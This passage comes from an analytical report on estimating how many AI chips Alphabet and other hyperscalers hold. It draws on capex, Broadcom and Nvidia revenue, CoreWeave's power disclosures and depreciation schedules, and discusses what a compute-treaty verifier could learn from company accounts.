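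| Amazon | December 31 | Purchases of property and equipment | Equipment | No, the class includes warehouse equipment |
| Meta | December 31 | Purchases of property and equipment | Servers and network assets | Nearly, the class adds only network equipment |
| Oracle | May 31 | Capital expenditures | Computer, network, machinery and equipment | No, the class includes other machinery |

Meta's label is the most useful of the five as evidence of AI compute holdings. Meta reports in dollars what Alphabet reports only as a rounded percentage, but it puts H100 servers in the same class as servers that store photographs.

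Among the hyperscalers' property totals, Amazon's is the least useful guide to computing equipment, because it includes warehouses, delivery equipment and robots along with data centers. Amazon also reports property separately for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The AWS figure excludes most of the warehouses but still includes the data center buildings. It also excludes the computing equipment that Amazon assigns to its retail business, since the company divides shared equipment among its businesses by usage.

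Even if the labels matched, the five companies' figures would be hard to add together because their audited balances have different dates. Oracle's is from the end of May, Microsoft's from the end of June and the others' from the end of December. A declaration for the whole American industry would need a single date, so at least two of the five companies would have to rely on unaudited figures to cover a gap of several months.

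### What no filing discloses

None of these companies discloses in its annual or quarterly reports how many AI chips it holds, which chip models it has, what each data center contains, or what share of its servers it uses for AI. SEC rules do not require these disclosures, and competitors would want the information.

Alphabet does not report what share of its technical infrastructure is used for AI, partly because of how it manages that infrastructure. It runs the infrastructure centrally and charges the cost to its businesses, generally according to usage, headcount or revenue. It does not use asset figures to evaluate those businesses, so it publishes none for them. The cost of developing its general AI models goes into "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure combines researchers' pay, computing costs and corporate expenses such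 as some legal fines. The share used for AI may also be unstable, since a company can move a server from one kind of work to another without changing its asset accounts.

Of the four gaps, the missing chip models matter most for an estimate, because TPU models vary so much in computing power.

### Audited figures, reviewed figures and delay

Auditors examine the financial statements and notes in the annual report, but not management's discussion or earnings calls. In the *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data* (2026) section of Alphabet's annual report, the auditor concludes that the accounts for 2025 "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. The audit therefore covers the year-end column of the property table, the split between American and foreign assets, and the capex for the year.

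Alphabet's quarterly figures are unaudited, so they are checked less thoroughly than its annual ones. SEC rules require an outside accountant to review them before filing, but a review consists mostly of asking managers questions and checking whether the numbers look plausible. The $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service on June 30, 2026 has had only this review.

Large companies must file a 10-Q within 40 days of the end of a quarter and a 10-K within 60 days of the end of the year. Alphabet reports sooner. Alphabet (2026) released its second-quarter results on July 22, 22 days after the quarter closed, and its third-quarter report came after 28 days. The auditor's report on its internal controls for 2025 is dated February 4, 2026, 35 days after the end of the year. States have a similar amount of time to send their monthly nuclear reports to the IAEA.

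The long interval between audits is a bigger problem. Until Alphabet publishes its 2026 annual report in early 2027, the latest audited figures for its property are those for December 31, 2025. Alphabet expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion during 2026, about as much as the original cost of all the technical infrastructure it had in service at the start of the year ($203.7 billion).

The unaudited reports fill that interval, but they could become less frequent. In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and SEC chairman Paul Atkins supported the idea. Alphabet was still filing quarterly in October 2026. If it had reported only every six months, the public would have had no filing on the first half of 2026 until July. By then, the company had spent $80.6 billion and its unfinished assets had grown by more than half.

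## Estimating chip numbers from spending

Alphabet publishes its capex every quarter, but not how many chips the money bought. Analysts can estimate that number by working out how much of the total went on AI chips and dividing by the price of one chip. This works reasonably well for companies that buy most of their chips from Nvidia, but badly for Google, which designs many of its own chips (TPUs), pays far less for them and keeps the price secret. The accounts of Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, are a better guide to how many Google has.

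### The conversion formula

The calculation has two steps:

Number of AI chips = capex × technical share × server share × accelerator share ÷ cost per accelerator

H100-equivalents = number of AI chips × performance per chip

The technical share is the fraction of capex spent on technical infrastructure, and the server share is the fraction of that spent on servers. The accelerator share is the fraction of server spending that pays for AI chips. It excludes spending on ordinary servers, storage servers and the other parts of AI servers. Epoch AI calculates performance per chip by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. A TPU v7 (Ironwood) comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

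Outsiders know Alphabet's capex exactly and can make a good guess at the technical and server shares. The accelerator share is much harder to estimate. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) had the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* when they tried to measure how much AI adds to American output, because the big cloud providers do not formally separate AI from their older services.

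### One quarter of Alphabet's spending

The second quarter of 2026 makes a good test, because Alphabet's executives gave a server share for it. Capex was $44.9 billion.

The cost of Alphabet's office space grew by $2.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 3 percent of capex for the period, so a technical share of capex of 90 to 97 percent seems reasonable. Alphabet's executives put the server share at about 60 percent, which could be rounded from anything between 58 and 62 percent.

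The best evidence for the accelerator share is the price of a typical AI server. The chips make up 61 percent of the cost of an H100 server at Rahman's prices, and 72 percent in an estimate that Epoch AI cites. Accelerators would account for about 30 percent of Alphabet's server spending if half of it went to AI servers and chips were 61 percent of their cost, and about 70 percent if nearly all of it went to AI servers and chips were 72 percent of their cost.

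The cost per accelerator depends on which chips Google bought, and Alphabet's technical infrastructure includes both its own TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, while an Nvidia B300 bought as part of a larger system costs about $43,000. The two chips are about equally fast. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the TPU v7 and about 5,000 trillion for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300. At that speed, a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

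| | Fewest chips | Most chips | Most ÷ fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion | 1.0 |
| Technical share | 90% | 97% | 1.08 |
| Server share | 58% | 62% | 1.07 |
| Accelerator share | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Spending on AI chips | $7.0 billion | $18.9 billion | 2.7 |
| Cost per accelerator | $43,000 | $12,000 | 3.6 |
| Number of AI chips | 164,000 | 1,575,000 | 9.6 |
| Performance per chip | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.92 |
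| H100-equivalents | 409,000 | 3,620,000 | 8.9 |

Uncertainty about the cost per accelerator widens the range most, by a factor of 3.6, followed by uncertainty about the accelerator share. Alphabet's executives disclose the server share, but knowing it exactly would narrow the range by only about 7 percent.

The true number is almost certainly well inside these limits, because Google buys both kinds of chip. The high case is also slightly inconsistent, because a $12,000 chip makes up less of its server's cost than a $43,000 chip does. The accelerator share would therefore probably be low in a quarter when Google bought only TPUs.

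A middle case might use a technical share of 95 percent, a server share of 60 percent and an accelerator share of 50 percent, which leaves $12.8 billion for AI chips. Split evenly between the two types, that would buy about 533,000 TPUs and 149,000 GPUs, together equivalent to 1.6 million H100s. But the even split is a guess, and changing it can double the number of chips for the same spending. If 20 percent of the money went to TPUs, Google would have bought about 450,000 chips in all, and if 80 percent did, about 910,000.

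Even a perfect conversion of Alphabet's capex into chip numbers would not match the number of chips on its premises, because Alphabet has unpaid equipment bills and holds TPUs for sale.

### Why self-designed chips break the price step

A TPU v7 and an Nvidia B200, the model before the B300, cost similar amounts to make. Epoch AI puts the manufacturing cost at $4,600 to $5,500 for the TPU and $5,700 to $7,300 for the B200. Google pays $9,800 to $14,700 for the TPU, while a buyer of Nvidia's GB200 systems pays $33,000 to $42,000 for each B200. The owner of a B200 therefore records it at about three times the cost of a comparable TPU. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI's TPU prices cover only the chip module, while its GB200 prices include some of the surrounding equipment.

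The difference is mostly profit margin. A supplier with a gross margin of m sells a chip for its production cost divided by 1 − m. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's margin at 75 to 80 percent and Broadcom's margin on TPUs at about 60 percent. At 60 percent, Broadcom would charge $12,500 for a chip that cost it $5,000.

Nobody outside Google and Broadcom knows Broadcom's margin exactly. Epoch AI estimates that it is between 50 and 65 percent, based largely on hints from Broadcom's executives. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would cost Google $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent. Even if an analyst knew the exact manufacturing cost, the highest plausible price would be 43 percent above the lowest.

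Design costs add to the gap. US accounting rules require companies to expense research and development as they incur it, so the salaries of Google's TPU designers don't appear in its property and equipment note. Nvidia expenses its designers' salaries too, but it recovers them through its prices, so a company that buys Nvidia chips records part of Nvidia's design cost as the cost of its own equipment. Google's equipment cost does include Broadcom's share of the TPU design work, because the price Google pays Broadcom covers it.

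Amazon's accounts have the same problem. Trainium2, a chip Amazon designs, has about two-thirds of an H100's speed and costs the company about $4,000, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI. The next table compares what different owners pay for one H100-equivalent. It uses Epoch AI's prices, with Rahman's conversion rates for the two older TPUs.

| Chip | Cost to its owner | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent |
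|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.2 | $13,500 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |
| Nvidia H100 (2025 price) | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,200 |

A million dollars buys 39 H100s, or enough TPU v6e chips to equal about 227 H100s. Even among TPUs, one H100-equivalent costs three times as much in v5e chips as in v6e chips. An analyst who knew exactly how much Google had spent on TPUs would still need to know which generations it bought.

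The same type of chip can also have different book values at different companies. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* describes a sale of about 400,000 TPU v7 chips to the AI developer Anthropic for about $10 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip, roughly double what Google pays, though some of the difference may be for racks and other equipment.

H100-equivalents are approximate. Epoch AI warns that chips differ in memory and software as well as speed, so the best chip depends on the job. Tom's Hardware reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs achieve about 90 percent of their peak speed on common AI models, while GPUs achieve 70 to 80 percent. If that is right, TPUs do perhaps a fifth more work than GPUs for the same number of H100-equivalents.

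### Broadcom's revenue as evidence of TPU volume

Broadcom turns Google's TPU design into a physical chip, orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Google does not disclose these purchases, but Broadcom is a public company, so its accounts include the revenue from them.

Epoch AI starts with the $12.2 billion in revenue that Broadcom reported from AI chips and networking in its 2024 financial year. Broadcom's executives have said that custom AI chips make up 65 to 70 percent of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer for these chips, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Subtracting that leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

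For 2025, the same calculation starts with $20 billion and a custom-chip share of 65 percent, which gives $13 billion. If Google accounted for about 90 percent of that, it spent around $12 billion. Epoch AI settles on $12 billion to $13 billion after comparing this with other analysts' estimates of $11 billion to $13 billion, and with a projection that scales up Google's 2024 TPU spending by the 75 percent growth in its capex. The projection is a weak check on capex-based estimates because it assumes that TPU spending and capex grew at the same rate.

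Converting the money into chips requires a price for each TPU generation and a guess at how many of each Broadcom delivered. Epoch AI bases the guess on news reports and conversations with experts, which suggest that a TPU production line switches quickly from one model to the next, with little overlap.

The estimate is roughly 2 million TPUs a year in both 2024 and 2025. Google's spending on them rose by about 70 percent between the two years, but the number of chips hardly changed because the average price rose from about $3,600 to about $6,250. An outsider who assumed that chip numbers grew in line with spending would have greatly overestimated the number for 2025.

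Google's TPU chips accounted for only about 14 percent of its roughly $90 billion of capex in 2025. The rest paid for buildings, networking, the servers around the TPUs, Nvidia hardware and other items. An analyst who estimated the number of TPUs from capex and assumed a 10 percent share would have undercounted them by more than a quarter.

Spending is also a misleading guide to which chips provide the most computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that Google spent about $18 billion on Nvidia's data center products in 2025, including networking, which is more than it paid for TPU chips. Yet TPUs provide almost four-fifths of Google's accumulated computing power.

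Broadcom's revenue is good evidence of how much Google spent on TPUs, but weaker evidence of how much computing power it got. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about how quickly Google moved to newer models. Its estimates of total TPU spending and the number of chips rose by only 3 percent and 5 percent, but its estimate of the chips' combined computing power rose by 36 percent. Broadcom's accounts do not break down sales by TPU model, so they could not have been used to determine which version was right.

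Broadcom's revenue is also becoming a less reliable guide to Google's holdings. Broadcom now has TPU orders from Anthropic, so an analyst must subtract those chips before assigning the rest to Google. Tom's Hardware reports that another chip company, MediaTek, helped to develop the TPU v7. Broadcom's revenue would not include any TPUs that Google bought through MediaTek.

### How Epoch AI works out who owns the Nvidia chips

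For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI also starts with the supplier's revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide the chips among owners. It uses the owners' capex only to check whether the result is plausible.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter and often says roughly how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch AI calculates chip numbers by dividing each generation's revenue by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on the results when he said that, excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell.

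That is a good result for a method based on public revenue figures, but the Hopper half of the test isn't fully independent. Epoch AI had already raised its Hopper price assumptions partly because of Huang's statement. Without that adjustment, the model's Hopper count would have been further from his.

The next step is to work out how much each hyperscaler bought. Nvidia has said repeatedly that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue, but it does not disclose each company's share. For 2024, Epoch AI averages estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. It then adjusts the shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's statements about the group as a whole.

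| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Because Nvidia's statements limit the total, an overestimate for one company tends to mean an underestimate for another. The combined figure is therefore probably more reliable than the estimate for any one company.

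Hyperscalers also get more chips per dollar than smaller buyers. If they make up a fraction h of the market and receive a discount d, they get (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. If they make up half the market and receive a discount of 5 to 10 percent, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips, and Epoch AI raises its counts accordingly.

Epoch AI uses simpler methods for other chips. It assigns all TPUs made through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. For GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD, it extends Omdia's 2024 estimates into 2025, with wide margins of error. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of two large data centers in Memphis, which lags behind the company's purchases.

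### Where capex helps and where it doesn't

Capex is informative for Microsoft and Meta because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. An analyst can multiply Nvidia's revenue by the estimated share that comes from one company, then compare the result with that company's capex. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's implied share of each company's capex rose through 2023 and reached about 30 percent in 2024, which fits the shift towards AI.

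For 2025, the comparison led Epoch AI to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue to 13 or 14 percent. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of that revenue, the portion of its capex going to Nvidia would have fallen, even though Meta was spending rapidly on AI. The higher estimate produces a slight rise instead.

Epoch AI also sketched a model based directly on capex, much like the formula above. In that model, Meta accounts for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and Microsoft for about 18 percent, both around 15 percent below the figures Epoch AI adopted. Capex therefore gives roughly the right answer for companies that buy most of their chips from one supplier, but at Microsoft's scale a 15 percent error is still a very large number of chips.

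The same check is much weaker for Google. Google's capex in 2025 was about $90 billion, $18 billion more than Meta's $72 billion. Epoch AI thinks Google spent significantly more than $18 billion on TPUs and the data centers that house them. Google could therefore have spent more than Meta overall and still bought less from Nvidia, which is what the analysts' estimates suggest. But the capex figures are also consistent with many other splits between TPUs and GPUs.

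Amazon's chip numbers are harder still to estimate, because its capex pays for warehouses as well as its own chips. Oracle's are easier in one respect, because it leases its data centers and has said that the vast majority of its capex goes on equipment. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore probably buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's, and Epoch AI raised its estimate for Oracle for this reason.

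### The latest totals

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (interval 3.1 million to 4.5 million). The five American hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

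Epoch AI calculates the interval for TPUs by running its model thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs and taking the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This interval is far narrower than the ninefold range in the Alphabet example, which is a strong argument for starting with the supplier's revenue.

However, the interval is reliable only if the model's assumptions are roughly right. If the 36 percent increase in January 2026 applied evenly to all TPUs, the earlier assumptions would put Google's TPUs at about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the current interval. A treaty verifier should probably allow for more uncertainty than the published interval does.

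Two companies' intervals for chip holdings can overlap even when it is fairly clear which one has more. Epoch AI points out that part of the uncertainty about Nvidia chips comes from the total number sold, which shifts the estimates for every owner in the same direction.

The totals count chips that suppliers have sold, including those not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating, assuming installation takes three months. The totals exclude Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia reports this inventory only in dollars, so converting it to chips requires another cost model.

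The estimates are also old for a company growing as fast as Alphabet. Its capex was $132 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to the quarterly figures Rijo gives, compared with about $91 billion in all of 2025. Google may well have bought more computing power since the period these estimates cover than it had at the end of 2024.

Epoch AI does not recommend using its figures to understand what companies own in a financial sense, because it assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. A declaration based on company accounts would need those criteria.

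### CoreWeave's disclosed count

CoreWeave rents out AI computing power and does little else. It is the largest of the "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI, and it mainly uses Nvidia GPUs. In March 2025, before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration document with the SEC that gave both the number of GPUs it was running and its active power capacity:

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
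|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |

During 2024, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW. If it retired none of its older chips, each new GPU needed 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nearly all the GPUs Nvidia sold that year were Hoppers, so Epoch AI takes this figure as an estimate of the power an installed H100 needs. Its separate engineering estimate is 1,454 watts, about 1 percent lower.

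CoreWeave stopped giving GPU counts in 2025 but still reported its power capacity every quarter. Capacity rose by 490 MW over the year to 850 MW. Most of the new chips were Blackwells, which Epoch AI estimates need 2,080 to 2,258 watts each. After allowing for the mix of chip models and installation time, Epoch calculates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs (interval 237,000 to 258,000). That brings the total running at the end of 2025 to about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100-equivalents (interval 758,000 to 805,000).

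Epoch AI then checks the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes that CoreWeave charges $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell and rents each one out 80 percent of the time. The 250,000 GPUs from 2024 would earn 250,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8, or about $3.5 billion a year. The chips that CoreWeave added during 2025 bring the estimate to $4.93 billion, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

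The match is encouraging, but Epoch AI chose round numbers for the rents. If the true rents were 10 percent higher, about 10 percent fewer GPUs would produce the same revenue. The comparison with revenue can therefore rule out a large error in the count, but not an error of a few percent.

Data center power provides another check on the main estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100-equivalents, 6 percent fewer than the main estimate. This check is not fully independent because it relies on another Epoch AI estimate.

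The number of chips that CoreWeave owned but had not yet installed is the least certain part of the estimate. Including them, Epoch AI puts the company's total at 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100-equivalents. Its explanation gives 79,000 uninstalled GPUs, but its totals with and without them differ by only about 23,000. CoreWeave's power capacity and revenue could not show which number is right, because a GPU in storage uses no power and earns no revenue.

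The interval for CoreWeave's running chips is only about 3 percent either side of the estimate, in large part because the company disclosed a count. Half of the GPUs in the 2025 total come from that count, so they did not have to be estimated from prices, margins or market shares. Epoch AI also used the count to confirm its power figure for Hoppers.

Even without the disclosed count, CoreWeave's power capacity would have given a close estimate of its new GPUs for 2024. Epoch AI's engineering estimate of 1,454 watts per GPU would have given 199,000, compared with the disclosed 197,000. This conversion depends on knowing which chips a company runs, which was possible for CoreWeave because it buys from one supplier, whose sales in 2024 were almost all of one generation. Google runs several generations of TPUs alongside Nvidia GPUs, so a power figure for its data centers would be harder to convert.

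CoreWeave's capex would have been a poorer guide to its chip numbers than its power capacity, even though the company does little besides AI. Early in 2026, it expected to spend $30 billion to $35 billion that year and to add about 850 MW, enough for about 376,000 GPUs if all the new chips were B300s. That is $80,000 to $93,000 of capex per GPU, roughly twice the price of the chip, so dividing capex by the chip price would have overstated the number of new GPUs. Some of the money was presumably for capacity that would open in 2027.

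An estimate of chip numbers can be far off when the company has not published a count. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on satellite images and company statements about two of the data centers that use them. In February, Amazon said that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate by 44 percent. Amazon's figure is also uncertain, because the company described the chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or running, and gave no date for the count. Epoch AI suggests a margin of error of about 10 percent, or 140,000 chips, to allow for this.

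## What depreciation schedules reveal about the age and retirement of servers

Companies scrap, sell and store old servers, so the number of chips a company has bought differs from the number it holds. Annual reports don't list the servers that leave. Depreciation gives an indirect estimate of how much equipment has gone and how old the rest is, but the published figures are too coarse to make either estimate reliable.

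### Depreciation and age for one server

Most large companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year:

Annual depreciation = (original cost − residual value) ÷ useful life

Residual value is what the company expects to get for the equipment when it has finished with it. With no residual value, two years of depreciation on the $328,000 server with eight H100s come to $109,333, at $54,667 a year. Dividing the total by the annual charge gives the server's age:

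Average age = accumulated depreciation ÷ annual depreciation

The annual charge alone reveals much less, because a company that planned to sell the same server after three years for $164,000 would also charge $54,667 a year. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, makes the general point that residual values can offset differences in useful life.

### Estimating disposals

The roll-forward connects one year's total with the next:

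Closing gross cost = opening gross cost + additions − disposals

Gross cost is the original cost of everything still on the books. Companies that don't publish their disposals usually publish the other three terms, or something close to them. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 gives these figures, which include assets not yet in service:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Opening gross cost, December 31, 2024 | 250.43 |
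| Cash purchases | + 91.45 |
| Increase in unpaid purchases | + 4.76 |
| Closing gross cost, December 31, 2025 | − 345.08 |
| Implied disposals | 1.56 |

Accumulated depreciation provides a second estimate, since a company removes an asset's depreciation along with its cost. Alphabet started the year with $79.39 billion of accumulated depreciation, added $21.14 billion and ended with $98.49 billion. Assets carrying $2.04 billion of depreciation must therefore have left the books.

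These two results can't both be right, because an asset's accumulated depreciation can't exceed its cost. The first estimate is too low by at least $0.5 billion, enough to buy about 12,000 H100s in finished servers. Some additions must therefore be missing from the table, and new finance leases may be among them. Alphabet took on $0.6 billion of these leases in the first half of 2025 alone, which would be enough to remove the contradiction.

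Exchange rates are a bigger source of error. When the dollar falls, the dollar value of foreign data centers rises without any purchase, which hides disposals. Alphabet's currency translation gain for 2025 was $2.5 billion after tax. That gain covers much more than property, but it suggests the error could be as large as the estimate.

Still, disposals were probably small. Two billion dollars is 0.8 percent of Alphabet's opening gross cost. Even if all of it was servers and network equipment, Alphabet disposed of only about 2.4 percent of that equipment during the year. Some of it may have been office furniture or a building, and Alphabet doesn't report disposals by class.

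Estimates that add up Google's TPU purchases without subtracting retirements are probably still roughly right. They will become less accurate around 2030 and 2031, when the equipment Alphabet bought during its much larger spending years of 2024 and 2025 reaches the end of a six-year life.

The same calculation for the first half of 2026, with property from acquisitions and new finance leases included, implies that assets costing $18.6 billion left the note. At least $7.1 billion of that was GFiber's reclassified property, so treating the whole figure as retired servers would be a serious error.

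### Why the roll-forward always balances

The roll-forward resembles the nuclear material balance, but a nuclear operator measures the closing inventory and can therefore find that something is missing. A company calculates closing gross cost as opening cost plus the additions its staff recorded, minus the disposals they recorded, so the ledger balances even if servers are missing.

If someone removes 1,000 servers from a data center without telling the accounts department, the company records no disposal, the servers' $328 million stays in gross cost, and the roll-forward still balances. It would also balance if the company had sold the servers and recorded the sale. The roll-forward equation has no term that corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF).

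An outsider's attempt to balance Alphabet's net property produces discrepancies because the outsider has an incomplete list of transactions. This explains both the $1.4 billion left over for early 2026 and the contradiction in the 2025 disposals. Alphabet's accountants have the complete list, so their difference should be zero whether or not the servers are there. Only a physical count, compared with the item-level disposal records, could produce an independent discrepancy.

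### How buildings distort average age

Alphabet's accumulated depreciation was 5.2 times its annual depreciation at the end of 2024 and 4.7 times at the end of 2025. The ratio fell to 3.9 by June 2026, if depreciation for the first half of the year is doubled to give an annual figure. This decline is consistent with very rapid equipment purchases, although GFiber's departure also affected the June figure.

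Alphabet depreciates servers and network equipment generally over six years and buildings over seven to 40, but it publishes one total for the accumulated depreciation of both. We therefore cannot conclude that Google's servers were 4.7 years old on average.

A hypothetical company owns $60 million of two-year-old servers with a six-year life and $40 million of ten-year-old buildings with a 15-year life.

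| | Original cost | Annual depreciation | Accumulated depreciation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $60 million | $10.0 million | $20.0 million | 2.0 |
| Buildings | $40 million | $2.7 million | $26.7 million | 10.0 |
| Combined | $100 million | $12.7 million | $46.7 million | 3.7 |

The combined ratio of 3.7 years is nearly double the age of the servers and lower than the average age of the property, which is 5.2 years when weighted by cost.

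The ratio can also rise suddenly when a company changes its accounting estimates. *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, from PYMNTS, reports that Microsoft lengthened the useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25 at the start of its 2027 fiscal year, in July 2026. If the hypothetical company did the same, it would spread the remaining $13.3 million of building cost over 15 more years instead of five. The combined ratio would rise from 3.7 to 4.3, although the age of the servers would not have changed.

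### Server lives at the four largest companies

According to Cooper, companies commonly used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now use five or six. Each of the five American hyperscalers has lengthened its depreciation period for servers in recent years, most of them more than once.

| Company | Assumed server life | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Lengthened by a year or two in 2023 |
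| Microsoft | Six years | Longer life for buildings in 2026 |
| Amazon | Five years for some equipment, six for the rest | Shortened from six to five for that equipment in early 2025 |
| Meta | Five and a half years for most servers | Lengthened to this figure in early 2025 |

The six-year depreciation period for Microsoft comes from the journalist 李's article *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (roughly, "Is the AI spending boom planting a depreciation time bomb?"). It also gives six years for Meta, but Cooper's figure for Meta is more specific and probably more accurate.

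Small changes in the assumed useful life of servers have a large effect on reported profit. Alphabet's 2023 extension added about $3 billion to its earnings guidance, according to *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* (Elder, 2026).

### The dispute over whether AI chips last that long

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of understating depreciation by assuming too long a life for their equipment. He put the understatement at about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 and called the practice one of the "common frauds of the modern era". Elder notes that Nvidia brings out a new chip architecture roughly every three years, which is hard to reconcile with a six-year life. 李 expects other companies to follow Amazon, which cited the faster pace of AI development when it shortened the assumed life of its servers.

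Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that he argued on November 18, 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

Cooper doesn't think the useful lives are unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the period a particular company expects to use an asset, so Amazon and Meta can reach different answers without either being dishonest. A company that assumes too long a life also faces higher charges later, or a loss when it retires equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it had decided to retire early. The prospect of such charges discourages overestimates, though only weakly for executives who expect to have left by then.

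Cooper's own complaint is that American rules, unlike international standards, don't require companies to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. Depreciation on AI infrastructure may therefore be too low in the early years even if nobody is manipulating it.

Rajgopal argues that old chips that still work don't prove the accounting right, because a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs. That seems correct, and it explains why the dispute matters less to a treaty than to shareholders. Burry is concerned with how long a chip stays profitable, but a verifier needs to know how long it can compute. If Nadella is right, a declaration that dropped chips after six years would leave out working hardware. Burry's view implies that hyperscalers will replace chips sooner and that more used ones will change hands.

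### The same eight chips at different book values

Two years after purchase, the eight-chip server could appear in the books at any of these values, assuming no residual value:

| Useful life | Annual depreciation | Net book value after two years | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $109,333 | $109,333 | 8 |
| 5 years | $65,600 | $196,800 | 8 |
| 5.5 years | $59,636 | $208,727 | 8 |
| 6 years | $54,667 | $218,667 | 8 |

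A verifier who compared two companies by net book value could conclude that one had twice as many chips as the other when both had the same number. Gross cost is $328,000 in every row.

When a company changes a server's estimated useful life, it adjusts only future depreciation charges, so the age formula gives the wrong answer even for a single server. If the owner of a two-year-old server cuts its life from six years to five, it spreads the remaining $218,667 over three years, or $72,889 a year. Dividing the accumulated depreciation by the new charge then gives an age of 1.5 years instead of two.

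Gross cost is also an imperfect guide, because it can fall while a company keeps the same chips. American rules require a company to write equipment down when it expects the equipment to bring in less cash than its book value, and the reduced value becomes the new cost. Rajgopal notes that companies usually apply this test to groups of assets, so a few obsolete chips in a profitable data center probably won't trigger a write-down.

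### Fully depreciated chips that still run

An H100 that went into service in early 2023 on a six-year schedule will have a net book value of zero in early 2029, though it may well still be running. Companies normally include an asset in gross cost until they retire it, so a register of gross cost would still list the H100, but a schedule of only current depreciation charges would not.

Some companies remove assets from their books once they are fully written off. Alphabet does this with acquired intangible assets such as patents, removing them from both gross cost and accumulated amortization. It states no such policy for property and equipment. If it adopted one, chips still in use would disappear from the property note on a predictable date, when they became fully depreciated.

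Alphabet could have had a lot of fully depreciated equipment on its books in 2025. Its servers and network equipment in service cost about $104 billion on average during the year. Depreciated over six years, they would account for $17.3 billion of the year's $21.1 billion total depreciation. That leaves $3.9 billion for about $130 billion of land, buildings and other assets, implying an average life of around 33 years. This is possible, since land doesn't depreciate. But if the true average was 20 years, these other assets would account for $6.5 billion of depreciation, and roughly $16 billion of the servers and network equipment would have to be fully depreciated. The annual report doesn't give enough information to tell which is closer.

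### Chips that a company sells or stores

When a company sells a server, it removes the original cost from its books, and the buyer records the price it paid. Suppose the eight-chip server sells for $80,000 after four years. The seller's gross cost falls by $328,000 and the buyer's rises by $80,000. An analyst who divided the buyer's spending by $41,000, the price per H100 in a new server, would count two chips instead of eight.

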